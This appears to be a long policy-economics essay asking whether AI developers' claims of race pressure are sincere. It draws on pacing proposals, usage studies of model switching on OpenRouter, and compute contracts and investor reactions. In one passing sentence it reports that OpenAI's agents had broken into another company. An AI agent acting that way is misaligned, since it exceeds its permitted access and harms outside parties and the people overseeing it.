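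Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown. He said Meta had delayed its Muse model on its own over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). If so, the pressure on Meta did not rule out every delay. However, his chief scientist had signed a letter that came close to saying the industry did need a general slowdown.

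On September 29 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) that the accord provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. None of these terms limits how fast a company may develop AI. The accord is voluntary and no court can enforce it, so signing it is little indication of whether a company would accept a binding limit.

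### Would a company that invented the pressure ask to be bound?

When a developer asks for binding rules that would limit how fast it can go, that is some evidence that it really fears its rivals, because the rules would hold them back too. A developer that had made the pressure up could slow down whenever it liked, so a legal limit would only take away its freedom to speed up later.

A company's call for a common limit is stronger evidence that it fears its rivals when making the call requires a sacrifice. Suppose a company that fears its rivals would call for a limit with probability 0.5, and a company that had invented the pressure would do so with probability 0.1. Someone who was 50% confident that the fear is real should be about 83% confident after hearing the call. But if calling for limits requires little sacrifice and makes a company look responsible, the second company might do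 it with probability 0.4, and the same listener should end at only about 56%.

Several critics think the companies gave up little by making these calls. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, told the companies that the easiest way not to build superintelligence was to agree not to build it. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian developer Cohere, said that a few dominant companies were asking to bend competition law and dictate terms to everyone else, and called this "a cartel by any other name". Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, similarly complained in November that rules for developers who can afford large legal teams would let incumbents shut out newcomers, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). Rules that apply only at the frontier would not affect a small firm until it reached the frontier, so the main danger is to companies that hope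 to catch up.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei is sincere but says all his proposals benefit Anthropic, which was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public. Karpf writes that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He also doubts that the evaluators Amodei proposes would restrain anyone. Amodei cites bank supervisors as a precedent, but they have power because the law requires banks to admit them. Evaluators who need the company's permission, and earn a fraction of the pay of the engineers at the next desk, may end up applying for jobs at the company.

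Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. A leading company might well like a rule that froze everyone's position. That is a plausible motive for Anthropic, but it doesn't explain why Altman, Musk and Hassabis agreed, since a freeze would have left their companies behind. They may have feared the technology, or expected that no freeze would happen and that agreeing would do them no harm. Their short public statements fit either explanation.

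A company's specific policy requests are better evidence of what its leaders believe than its general support for pacing. In 2025 OpenAI cited China when it asked for protection from state AI laws. In November 2026 Amodei asked for federal safety rules and also wanted states to remain free to go further in most areas. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes him opposing any weakening of companies' liability for harm. A company that used the race only to get lighter rules would have little reason to make these requests, though it could still hope that the rules would hurt its competitors more.

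A leader who asks for binding limits, even sincerely, shows only what he believes. He may have overestimated how quickly his rivals would move or how much business he would lose to them. The employees who signed the July letter know their own company's schedule well, but they also hear rumours about other companies.

### What Anthropic did by December

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published on November 30, proposed five principles for a law. Companies would have to assess risks before training a new frontier model or using it internally, submit to independent tests, and admit the embedded evaluators. A regulator could block models that passed certain capability thresholds without matching safeguards. Companies would also have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop future ones.

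Anthropic had taken some steps alone. It moved the pretraining of its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and set itself a 14-day waiting period. It also moved more than 100 employees from capabilities work to alignment and security, according to La Nación's *Dario Amodei, de Anthropic, vuelve a proponer frenar el ritmo*. Amodei said no security incident caused the delay. These steps demand more of the company than an essay does, so they are better evidence of sincerity. They also show that a developer can slow down somewhat without waiting for its rivals.

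A six-week delay may be a large sacrifice for a company yet barely postpone the arrival of dangerous AI. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, because research would continue while pretraining is on hold. That estimate comes from a model with wide uncertainty, and Lifland's organisation, the AI Futures Project, wants a full pause.

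The gap between the two waiting periods is more informative. Amodei was willing to have Anthropic wait 14 days alone, but he wanted a law that would make everyone wait 60 to 90. Competitive pressure would produce this pattern, because a longer wait is less risky for Anthropic when its rivals have to wait too. But so would a preference for sacrifices he may never have to make. He could distinguish the two explanations by lengthening Anthropic's own wait if Congress fails to act.

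Investors did not seem alarmed. Anthropic had gone public earlier in November at $83 a share, and on the morning after the essay's main points became known its shares were up about 8%, at $98.85, according to Reuters figures in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (Parekh, 2026). A single morning's trading proves little, especially as investors may have had other reasons to buy, but it makes it harder to assume that announcing a delay is always expensive.

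Freedom Bunker reports that Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18. Hassabis had praised the direction of Amodei's plan in September, but Google may have scheduled the releases before then, and he had not promised to hold any of them back.

### Pacing with China while racing against it

The Internet Governance Project (2026), a research group that favours open digital markets, argues that AI companies want to believe two contradictory stories: that AI may escape human control, so the world must slow down together, and that America is racing an adversary, so it must go as fast as it can. The group finds it "hard to imagine a more incoherent policy stance", since the employees' letter would require cooperation with China, while Anthropic wants to deny China advanced chips and accuses Chinese developers of copying American models.

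The criticism applies to OpenAI too. Sixteen months after OpenAI cited the race in its requests to the White House, Altman was talking with officials there about the need to slow down. The risks may have grown in between, and OpenAI's own agents had just broken into another company, but officials who had heard both arguments could reasonably wonder which one OpenAI would make next.

Amodei answers that America can use part of the democracies' lead, which Anthropic defended in its essay on 2028, to work on safety. On this view, chip controls and pacing support each other, because the further behind China is, the longer American developers can wait without losing the lead. This position is consistent, and Amodei lists agreement with authoritarian governments as a third step that may prove much harder than the first.

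The third step is difficult in practice because China has to agree to it while America works to hold China back. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, attacked the September essay as an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve American dominance. Trump also rejected a slowdown.

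## Do customers leave a developer that falls behind?

Releasing a model two months late hurts a developer only if customers have a better alternative and take the trouble to switch. The developer may lose a lot of sales if customers mainly want the best model and can change supplier in an afternoon, but it has time for more tests if they have built their work around its product or like something about it that rivals don't offer. The switching cost is what a customer loses in money, time or convenience by changing supplier. The lower it is, the more truth there is in a developer's claim that market pressure prevents it from delaying a release.

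Most of the public evidence comes from OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers and companies can reach hundreds of competing models through one connection. OpenRouter counts use in tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Switching models there is about as easy as it could be, so if customers anywhere leave a developer that falls behind, customers on OpenRouter should. But *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) estimates that OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market for running language models. Nearly half its traffic in late 2025 was programming, and it doesn't cover people who use ChatGPT or Claude through the companies' own apps.

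### Three launches in early 2025

In *Demand for LLMs*, Fradkin (2025) tracked daily use of 249 models on OpenRouter from January 11 to April 11, 2025, and examined three launches. Google released Gemini 2.0 Flash, a fast and cheap model, on February 5. Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet on February 24, and Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March. Use of each model jumped soon after its launch, then levelled off within a few weeks.

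Fradkin found little sign that new models drew users from rival companies. Claude 3.7 clearly took users from Claude 3.5, but use of DeepSeek's models, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's Llama showed no obvious change. Neither of Google's launches visibly reduced use of other companies' models. If users chose on price and test scores alone, more would have switched. Claude 3.7 still had more users than Gemini 2.5 Pro at the end of the period, although it cost more ($3 per million input tokens, compared with $1.25) and scored lower on a coding test (60.4%, compared with 72.9%).

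Fradkin concludes that models differ both vertically and horizontally. Vertical differences are those everyone agrees on, such as one model making fewer mistakes. Horizontal differences are matters of taste or fit, so two customers facing the same prices choose different models. If horizontal differences are large, a developer can fall behind on tests and still keep customers who pay a good price. Fradkin can't tell whether users stayed with Claude for qualities the tests miss, for the brand, or because Claude worked better with their coding tools.

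Steady use of rival models is weaker evidence of loyalty than it seems. Total use of OpenRouter rose from around 50 billion tokens a day to over 250 billion during those three months, so every new customer could have gone to a competitor without reducing a developer's own use. Fradkin also had no comparison group, so other events in the same weeks could have hidden a loss. Google limited use of Gemini 2.5 Pro at first, so the model could not have taken many customers from rivals.

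Fradkin found plenty of multi-homing, which means using several suppliers' models at the same time. Two popular coding apps, Cline and Roo Code, sent most of their requests to Claude 3.7 but also made heavy use of Gemini 2.5 Pro. Two chat apps used different mixes. However, Fradkin measured this by app, so the variety could come from users who each stick to one model or from users who switch between several.

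### Fast turnover, but one main model per firm

A larger study, *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* (Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues, 2025), followed in December. It extended the OpenRouter records to the end of the year and added records of individual firms from Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. Two of the four authors work at Microsoft, and Fradkin is also at Amazon.

Turnover among the most popular models on OpenRouter was very fast in 2025. The top ten in December had about 60% of the platform's tokens, up from about 30% in September, and none of them had existed in February. The leading developer changed too. Anthropic's share peaked at 50% early in the year, Google's passed 40% by midyear, and xAI then took a large share from both with its coding model, Grok Code Fast 1.

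Some of this turnover is customers moving to a newer model from the same company. The most popular model among programmers went from Claude 3.5 to 3.7, then to 4 and 4.5, and Anthropic kept the revenue each time. Even the xAI launch hurt Anthropic less than the shares suggest. Use of Claude 4 Sonnet continued on its earlier course, so Anthropic's share fell because the total grew, not because existing customers left. xAI had also heavily subsidised its model and offered it free in Roo Code, so the launch is at least as much evidence that low prices attract customers as that late developers lose them.

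In the Azure records, about a quarter of firms used more than one model in a given month in mid-2023, and about half did by mid-2025. But most of the firms that used several models sent over 90% of their traffic to one model. Demirer and colleagues think these firms were mainly trying out alternatives.

This is weak evidence of loyalty to a developer, because OpenAI's models were the only widely used ones Azure sold during the study, and it did not yet offer Anthropic's. A firm that used GPT-4o on Azure and Claude through Amazon would count as using one model, while a firm that used two OpenAI models would count as using several. A firm with a single model can also replace it all at once. When GPT-4o came out in May 2024, the share of Azure firms using the two previous favourites fell immediately. Moving to a different developer is harder, but it happens. *The Reaction of Financial Markets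 to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) mentions a start-up called Lindy, which reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

In 2026 Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis published a version in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives*. Its abstract repeats the findings on turnover and the low price of open models, but does not mention single-model use or the estimates of how customers respond to price, which they had called preliminary in the working paper.

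### Do customers care about price?

Demirer and colleagues found that open models in late 2025 cost about 90% less than closed models with the same score on a combined index of tests. If customers cared only about price and scores, most should have switched to open models.

Two studies of OpenRouter appear to disagree about how much price matters. Economists measure this with price elasticity, the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. Demirer and colleagues estimated it at 1.11. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), in *State of AI*, found that a model 10% cheaper than another was used only 0.5–0.7% more, which implies an elasticity of 0.05–0.07, roughly a twentieth as large. Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues work for OpenRouter and for Andreessen Horowitz, an investor in OpenRouter, but the estimates differ because of the studies' methods.

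Aubakirova and colleagues plotted every model's price against its use and drew a line through the points. Expensive models also tend to be better, and the customers they gain through quality offset those they lose through price. The line can therefore be almost flat even if every customer watches prices closely. If a weak model at $1 and a strong one at $10 had equal use, the line between them would be flat, but either might still lose half its customers if it doubled its price while the other's price stayed the same.

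Demirer and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing companies that sold access to the same open model at different prices. The estimate was 0.55 when they ignored which model each company sold. It rose to 1.08 when they compared only sellers of the same model, and to 1.11 when they also allowed for lasting differences between sellers. Ignoring differences in quality between models had therefore roughly halved the estimate.

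Neither figure measures whether customers leave a developer that falls behind. The 1.11 covers choices between sellers of the same open model, and in some cases OpenRouter's software, which favours cheap sellers, selects the seller automatically. It can't show how many people would leave Claude if OpenAI released something better. If anything, 1.11 is low for nearly identical products, which suggests that speed, reliability or habit keeps some customers with the more expensive seller.

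Closed developers rarely cut the price of an ageing model. Weighted by use, closed models changed price in 0.9% of weekly observations, compared with 10.5% for open models. New closed models often start at about the price of the ones they replace, as Claude 4 Sonnet did. Closed developers therefore seem to compete mainly by offering a better model for the same price, which gives them more to lose from a late release than a company that can keep customers with a discount.

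### Paying more for a lower score

Nagle and Yue tried to estimate the cost of customers' reluctance to leave closed models. From May to September 2025, closed models had about 80% of OpenRouter's tokens and 96% of its revenue, although they were about six times as expensive as open models. Open models averaged roughly 90% of closed models' score on a test of graduate-level science questions. In the first half of 2024, the best open model took an average of 27 weeks to match the best closed one on that test, and a year later it took 13.

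Nagle and Yue then looked for cases where a customer used a closed model even though an open one was cheaper and scored higher. If all those customers had switched, the average price on the platform would have fallen by over 70%. Across the whole market, customers would have saved around $24.8 billion in 2025. That estimate is rough because it extrapolates from a platform with 1% of the business, and their other methods give figures from $20 billion to $48 billion. A higher test score also doesn't make a model better for every job, and a programmer may have good reason to pay more for code that needs less correction. Nagle and Yue suggest that customers stay because of switching costs, brand loyalty, distrust of foreign models and poor information, but they can't separate the effects of these factors.

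Much of what kept customers on closed models when better and cheaper open ones were available wouldn't stop them from leaving a closed developer that delayed for another closed developer. Taboga points out that banks, hospitals and public bodies need guarantees about data handling and a supplier they can hold legally responsible. Some also worry about Chinese laws that require companies to cooperate with state intelligence. These are good reasons for a bank to avoid DeepSeek, but they wouldn't stop it from switching from Anthropic to OpenAI.

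### The drop in 2026

By July 2026 open models had a much larger share of use on OpenRouter. Taboga, an economist at the Bank of Italy, estimated that closed models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI had 23% of its tokens that month. Taboga's study and Nagle and Yue's count different things, so the difference between 23% and Nagle and Yue's 80% does not show that American developers lost nearly three quarters of their share in a year.

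| Study | Whose models it counts | Period | Share of OpenRouter tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nagle and Yue | All closed models | Average, May to September 2025 | About 80% |
| Demirer and colleagues | All closed models | August 2025 | About 55% |
| Demirer and colleagues | All closed models | December 2025 | About 75% |
| Taboga | Closed models from four US developers | One week, January 2026 | 62% |
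| Taboga | Closed models from four US developers | One week, July 2026 | 23% |

Nagle and Yue average over five months and include every closed model, while Taboga takes single weeks and includes closed models from only four companies. His July week began four days after Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which came close to the best American models, so that week may have been unusual. Taboga says the two measures aren't directly comparable. Even studies that count the same thing differ. Demirer and colleagues put open models at 45% in August 2025, while Nagle and Yue never put them above 30%. In their own introduction, Demirer and colleagues also say that open models stayed below 30%.

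Taboga's two figures for 2026 make a fairer comparison. The four American companies' share fell from 62% to 23% in six months, which is too large a drop to put down to differences in counting. But their weekly tokens nearly tripled, from 4.6 trillion to 13.2 trillion, while everyone else's grew about fifteenfold, so the fall in share doesn't mean that customers deserted them. Many of the new tokens probably came from uses for which customers would not have paid American prices.

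The four companies' share of spending must also have been much larger than 23%. If their tokens still cost six times as much as the rest, as closed models' did in 2025, the companies would have collected about 64% of the spending. The true figure could be lower, because some newer open models are expensive. Kimi K3 launched at $3 per million input tokens, the same price as Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 2025.

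From these numbers, it seems that a slow developer mostly fails to win new customers, and only later loses existing ones. Missing that growth can badly hurt a company that is building data centres to serve several times its present business. The loss is also easy to exaggerate, because nobody can observe how many customers the company would have had if it had kept up.

### Which customers leave first

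Programmers are probably the least forgiving of a late release. On OpenRouter they use the most capable models of any group, adopt new ones quickly and will pay for an improvement. People who want translations use much weaker models and pay about $0.17 per million input tokens. In late 2025, those who used AI for trivia or marketing had not yet moved to the newest version of their favourite model. A developer three months behind may lose none of this business, because these customers were not going to buy its best model anyway.

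In December 2025 the best model available scored above 0.7 on the index of tests, but nine tenths of OpenRouter's tokens came from models that scored about 0.6 or less. Demirer and colleagues infer that for many uses the extra ability of the top models isn't worth the price. So a developer that is late with a top model risks losing only part of its sales, though that part may earn the most per token.

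Large companies have more to redo than individual programmers when they switch models. Taboga lists permissions, links to other software, and tests that staff have adjusted to one model's behaviour. A company that has connected a coding assistant to its internal systems will have to redo some of this work, then have its lawyers and security staff approve the new supplier. It is unlikely to do so for a rival that may lead for only a few weeks. A developer that has fallen behind is at greater risk when a large customer is choosing its first supplier or renewing a contract, because a customer that chooses a competitor will then be reluctant to leave it for the same reasons.

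Ordinary chatbot users fall somewhere in between. They can open a rival's app in seconds, often for free, but they can't easily transfer their old conversations or what the chatbot has learned about them. The usage studies leave these users out, which is a serious gap for OpenAI in particular. In one week of September 2025, OpenAI earned about $359,000 through OpenRouter while Anthropic earned $2.7 million, yet according to Taboga, OpenAI has the most consumer subscribers. Altman's "code red" over Google's Gemini 3 suggests he thought ChatGPT's users could leave.

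### Can a short lead win the whole market?

The lead in AI now changes so often that few customers could switch to each new leader. Epoch AI combines many test results into a single index of capability. GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The second-longest lead, held by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, the lead changed 17 times after Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. These figures are for single models, so a company that replaced its own leading model stayed ahead for longer.

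A seven-week lead could still be valuable if the customers it attracted stayed. Aubakirova and colleagues argue that some do. About 40% of the people who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025, or Gemini 2.5 Pro in June, were still using it in the fifth month, while those who started later left sooner. Aubakirova and colleagues think the early users had a problem that no previous model could solve, built their systems around the first model that could, and then had little reason to switch. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 4 Maverick never gained a similar group of lasting early users.

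This explanation is reasonable, but people who rush to a new model may be heavier users who would have stayed with any good model. The study's most striking case is GPT-4o mini, a small, cheap model that was never the most capable, so technical leadership can't fully explain the pattern. The study also counts someone who moves from Claude 4 Sonnet to Claude 4.5 as lost, which makes customers look less loyal to Anthropic than they are. Even in the groups with the best retention, most people had left by the fifth month.

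Going first can also be a disadvantage. In *Pricing and Competition for Generative AI*, Mahmood analyses a contest in which one company releases and prices a model before a second company does. Customers repeat a request until they get a satisfactory answer, so the average cost of a finished task is the price per attempt divided by the chance of success. If the first model charges 10 cents per attempt and succeeds half the time, a finished task costs 20 cents. A second model that succeeds 80% of the time can win the customer at any price below 16 cents per attempt.

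Because the second company knows its rival's price, it can always win at least one kind of task. Suppose there are two kinds, with equal demand that doesn't depend on price. If the second company's model is 3 times as likely as its rival's to succeed at one kind and 1.1 times as likely at the other, the company earns most by charging three times the rival's price and serving only the first kind, which leaves the other to the rival. But if the ratios are 1.6 and 1.5, the second company earns more by charging 1.5 times the rival's price and taking both. The first company then earns nothing, whatever price it set. In Mahmood's model, customers have no loyalties and each company sets its price only once, so real pioneers should do better. The result still shows why variety among customers matters so much to a company that has fallen behind.

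The market has room for several companies. Economists measure concentration by squaring each firm's percentage market share and adding the results, which gives 10,000 for a monopoly and 2,500 for four equal firms. On OpenRouter, translation was close to 8,000 in 2025, about the same as a market where one firm has 89% and another has the rest. Programming, health and marketing were between 3,000 and 5,000. The figure for all uses together was clearly lower, because different companies led in different fields.

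Some forces still keep the number of leading companies small. Training a top model takes so much money and computing power that the number of companies selling closed models on OpenRouter stayed at ten from April to December 2025. Companies with many users also collect conversations and corrections that help them train the next model, which could make a temporary lead permanent. The size of this advantage depends on whether rivals can get the same benefit by training on the leader's answers. Anthropic has accused three Chinese developers of using more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers for this purpose. The accusation is contested, and Taboga considers the value of such data an open question.

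A small group of companies that keep overtaking one another seems more likely than a single winner. The leader's product also loses value quickly. The price of GPT-4's level of ability fell by a factor of about a thousand in two years. A leader also can't always serve everyone who wants its product. Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers for a time after releasing Kimi K3 because it lacked the computing power. A developer that ships a few weeks late will therefore probably lose some programmers and some new business, but has a good chance of winning much of that back with its next model. A delay of six months would be far more dangerous, because that is longer than the four-month lag Epoch AI found between open and closed models.

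This would change if AI sped up its own development enough for a leader to stay ahead permanently. The usage records can't rule that out, because they cover a period when every leader that lost its place did so within about a year.

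## How much pressure comes from investors and spending plans?

A developer may keep most of its customers through a delay and still struggle to afford one, because it owes rent on its data centres whether or not it has a new model to sell. Developers sign for this computing power years ahead, using money they raised by promising to lead, and then need fast growth to cover the payments. The contracts create real pressure, but the companies chose to sign them.

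### From a promise to a monthly bill

The steps are easiest to follow in Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public. Mint's *The biggest takeaways from Anthropic’s IPO prospectus* reports that Anthropic had already raised $141.1 billion and hoped to sell roughly $100 billion of shares. Mint cited unnamed people familiar with the matter who expected a valuation between $1.5 trillion and $2 trillion.

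Anthropic then took on financial obligations based on this money and the prospect of more. Since late 2025 it has committed at least $417 billion to renting chips and servers, and it must pay this however its business performs, according to TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions*. It has to book much of this capacity years in advance, before it knows how much customers will use, as The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) explains. The New York Times counted agreements worth up to $807 billion over the coming decade, including some that are still conditional.

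Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company and a competitor, up to $120.5 billion under terms that run into 2029. The payments reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceXAI has delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December 2026 (Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* (2026) quotes the terms). Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $5.6 billion a month, so at that level the full monthly payment would equal more than half of its revenue.

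Falling prices make it harder to pay these bills by selling the same product. The research company Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text, at a fixed level of performance, fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in 2026. A developer still selling the quality of 2024 would have to sell 34 times as much to earn the same revenue. Developers can charge more for better models, and TechCentral.ie reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in its latest quarter came from models less than six months old. Anthropic would not have lost all of that revenue without those releases, since many customers had moved up from an older Claude, but it would have been selling an ageing product while prices fell sharply.

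These contracts pressure Anthropic more over years than over weeks. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, calculates that the company had $131 billion on hand and took in $3.9 billion more cash than it spent in the first half of the year. If a delayed release reduced one quarter's revenue by a fifth, Anthropic would lose about $3.4 billion, less than 3% of the $131 billion. It could absorb several such delays, but not a long period without growth.

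Outside shareholders can't easily force Anthropic to go faster. A single special share gives a company organised by the co-founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and a trust whose members have no financial stake can generally choose a majority of the board. Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so it must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated public purpose. Unhappy investors can sell their shares or demand better terms the next time Anthropic needs money, but because it has $131 billion, that threat is weaker than it would be for a company that has to raise money every year.

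### OpenAI's bills

OpenAI is much closer to the second position. It has not published a prospectus, so its figures come mostly from leaks and investor presentations. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, relays OpenAI's 2025 accounts, which the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the Financial Times verified. They show $13.07 billion in revenue and $34 billion in costs. Close to half of those costs went to Microsoft.

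In February 2026 OpenAI told investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on computing power. A presentation in July raised this to $856 billion, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). The presentation also lowered the expected cash burn, the amount by which spending exceeds incoming cash, to $278 billion. *OpenAI sees cash burn nearing $280 billion by 2030* (Milwaukee Sun) gives the period as 2026 to 2030. For cash burn to fall while spending on computing rises, OpenAI must be assuming much higher revenue.

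OpenAI's revenue has been disappointing so far. Reports in September put its run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a year, near $70 billion, but the figure turned out to be about $50 billion. It was still about $50 billion at the end of November, nearly 20% below the company's internal target, according to Freedom Bunker's *From Bad To Worse* (2026). Freedom Bunker is hostile to OpenAI, but it is relaying a Wall Street Journal report based on unnamed sources, who blamed the shortfall on a cool reception for the GPT-6.2 model. The Journal now puts OpenAI's computing bill at around $750 billion through the end of the decade. It is unclear whether the company has cut its plans since July or whether the July figure counted different things.

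On December 1, The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026) reported, also from unnamed sources, that OpenAI would burn another $40 billion in 2027. CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported that the company forecast $105 billion in revenue for 2027. To meet that forecast, its revenue run rate would have to average more than twice the November level.

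OpenAI therefore still depends on new investors. It is trying to raise $20 billion at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, after first aiming for at least $30 billion at $1.4 trillion (Denar.mk's *„OpenAI“ очекува годинава да потроши 45 милијарди долари*). The $20 billion would cover six months of the cash it expects to burn in 2027. Sam Altman called a stock market listing this year "ill-advised", and the company plans to wait until 2027, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. OpenAI has good reason to worry about looking slow for even a few months, because it may be negotiating with investors at the time.

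Some of those investors also profit from the spending. Google and Amazon own shares in Anthropic, rent computing power to it and resell its models, and Microsoft has similar roles at OpenAI. When a developer expands, these companies can gain both from their shares and from the computing power they rent out. The International Monetary Fund is concerned that if AI made less money than expected, share prices would fall, debts would become harder to repay, and suppliers would not receive the revenue they were counting on.

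### Investors also punish spending

Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent company), Meta and Microsoft build data centres for their own AI and, in most cases, for other developers. Their capital spending (on long-lived assets such as buildings and chips) exceeded $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 84% from a year earlier. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined plans for the whole year at $720–740 billion, compared with a little over $640 billion planned in January.

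Investors responded by cutting almost $900 billion from the four companies' market value after the results came out, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which summarises a Financial Times report. In the table, free cash flow is the cash the business generates minus capital spending.

| Company | Planned 2026 capital spending, in January | The same, in October | Free cash flow, third quarter | Shares after the results |
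|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | Down 7% |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | Down 13% |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | Down, by less than Alphabet |
| Microsoft | Over $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | Almost unchanged |

Microsoft was the only one of the four companies with cash left over, and its shares hardly moved, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026). Demand for AI was strong, with Amazon's cloud revenue up 39% and Microsoft's Azure up 48%, so Microsoft's stable share price suggests that investors minded the spending. But slower growth in Alphabet's search business gave its shares another reason to fall, and its managers admitted that AI answers did not yet earn as much from advertising as ordinary search links.

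If shareholders were the main cause of the building boom, higher spending should have pleased them. Instead, managers seem to want to spend more than their shareholders do, and they are borrowing to do it. Together with Oracle, the four companies issued $218 billion of bonds in the first nine months of 2026, and Bank of America estimates that capital spending by the largest cloud companies could reach $1,163 billion in 2027. But one week of share prices can't show how investors would have treated a company that cut back, and they might have punished it even more for giving up its place in the race.

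### Is spending too little the bigger risk?

The argument for signing such contracts is that a company can survive paying for idle computers but may not survive falling behind. A rough check using Anthropic's costs suggests that booking too much capacity is a slightly worse mistake than booking too little. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent 55 cents of every dollar of revenue on computing power and infrastructure. If that ratio holds, the company forgoes 45 cents for each dollar of demand it lacks the capacity to serve, and wastes 55 cents for each dollar of demand it books capacity for that never comes.

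The calculation leaves out some good reasons to spend more. Part of the 55 cents pays for training new models, so serving one more customer probably costs less than that. A customer whom Anthropic turns away may also choose a competitor and find it hard to switch back. The largest omission is that the next model will be late or weak if the company lacks the computing power to train it. How much to add for this depends on how decisive managers think a lead is. They will accept almost any amount of waste if they expect the winner to take everything, but not if they expect rivals to catch up within a few months. Managers who base a spending plan on the race narrative can therefore commit their company to contracts that reflect it.

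Executives' statements about spending are evidence of what they believe, but they are also part of a pitch. Kevin Scott's private warning to Microsoft about Google's computing power seems mostly to reflect what he believed, while the $1 billion that Musk wanted OpenAI to announce was partly meant to impress. A company that makes a large commitment shows staff, suppliers and investors that it intends to win, whether or not it needs all the computers.

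A prospectus is a pitch to investors, but a company can face legal action over what it says there. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's as claiming that the company will lose to its rivals unless it achieves recursive self-improvement, which means using its AI to build better AI. Anthropic also warns that its safety measures might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious competitors, TechCentral.ie reports. The warning is consistent with real competitive pressure, but companies list all kinds of risks in prospectuses, partly to protect themselves from lawsuits. Anthropic would probably have included this one even if it expected to lose little as a result. In CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton School, said the company was asking investors "to fund a race to more autonomous AI" while admitting that safety might not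 keep up.

### General AI as a business model

Some critics think AI companies are selling investors the promise of AGI itself. Brian Merchant made this argument in *AI Generated Business*, a 2024 report for the AI Now Institute, writing that the term had become "central to their marketing efforts". The institute has since argued that products already on sale may not justify the enormous sums needed to train ever larger models, but a breakthrough that is always close can. In this account, the prospect of a breakthrough also creates urgency, because if one company doesn't reach AGI, another will. The institute adds that warnings of catastrophe help the sales pitch by making the technology seem all-powerful.

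The institute notes that OpenAI and Microsoft reportedly agreed to define AGI as AI that can generate $100 billion in profits, which suggests that AGI was a commercial target, at least in their contract. It also notes that by March 2025 investors valued Safe Superintelligence, the start-up Ilya Sutskever founded after he left OpenAI in 2024, at $30 billion. In a 2025 survey it cites, 76% of almost 500 AI researchers thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The institute also points to the 1980s, when fear of Japanese dominance helped persuade the Reagan administration to put a billion dollars into a programme for general advances in AI, which the institute describes as a universally acknowledged failure.

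The best reply is that customers have since spent heavily on existing AI products. Anthropic's revenue rose from $1.16 billion in the first half of 2025 to $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and its third-quarter revenue exceeded that of the previous two quarters combined. More than 11,900 customers each brought in at least $100,000 in the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. Existing customers' spending had grown about ninefold. Anthropic also made a small operating profit in the second quarter. A bank that pays for Claude to write software is buying something it can use now, and that software would be just as useful if the researchers in the survey were right about AGI.

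But revenue of this size doesn't explain the whole share price. A valuation of $1.5 trillion would be about 22 times Anthropic's annualized third-quarter revenue. To suggest how large its market could become, Anthropic cited the value of all knowledge work done worldwide in 2025, about $40 trillion. Its annualized revenue is less than 0.2% of that. Investors who buy at this price are partly betting on machines that can do most office work, which is close to what many people mean by AGI.

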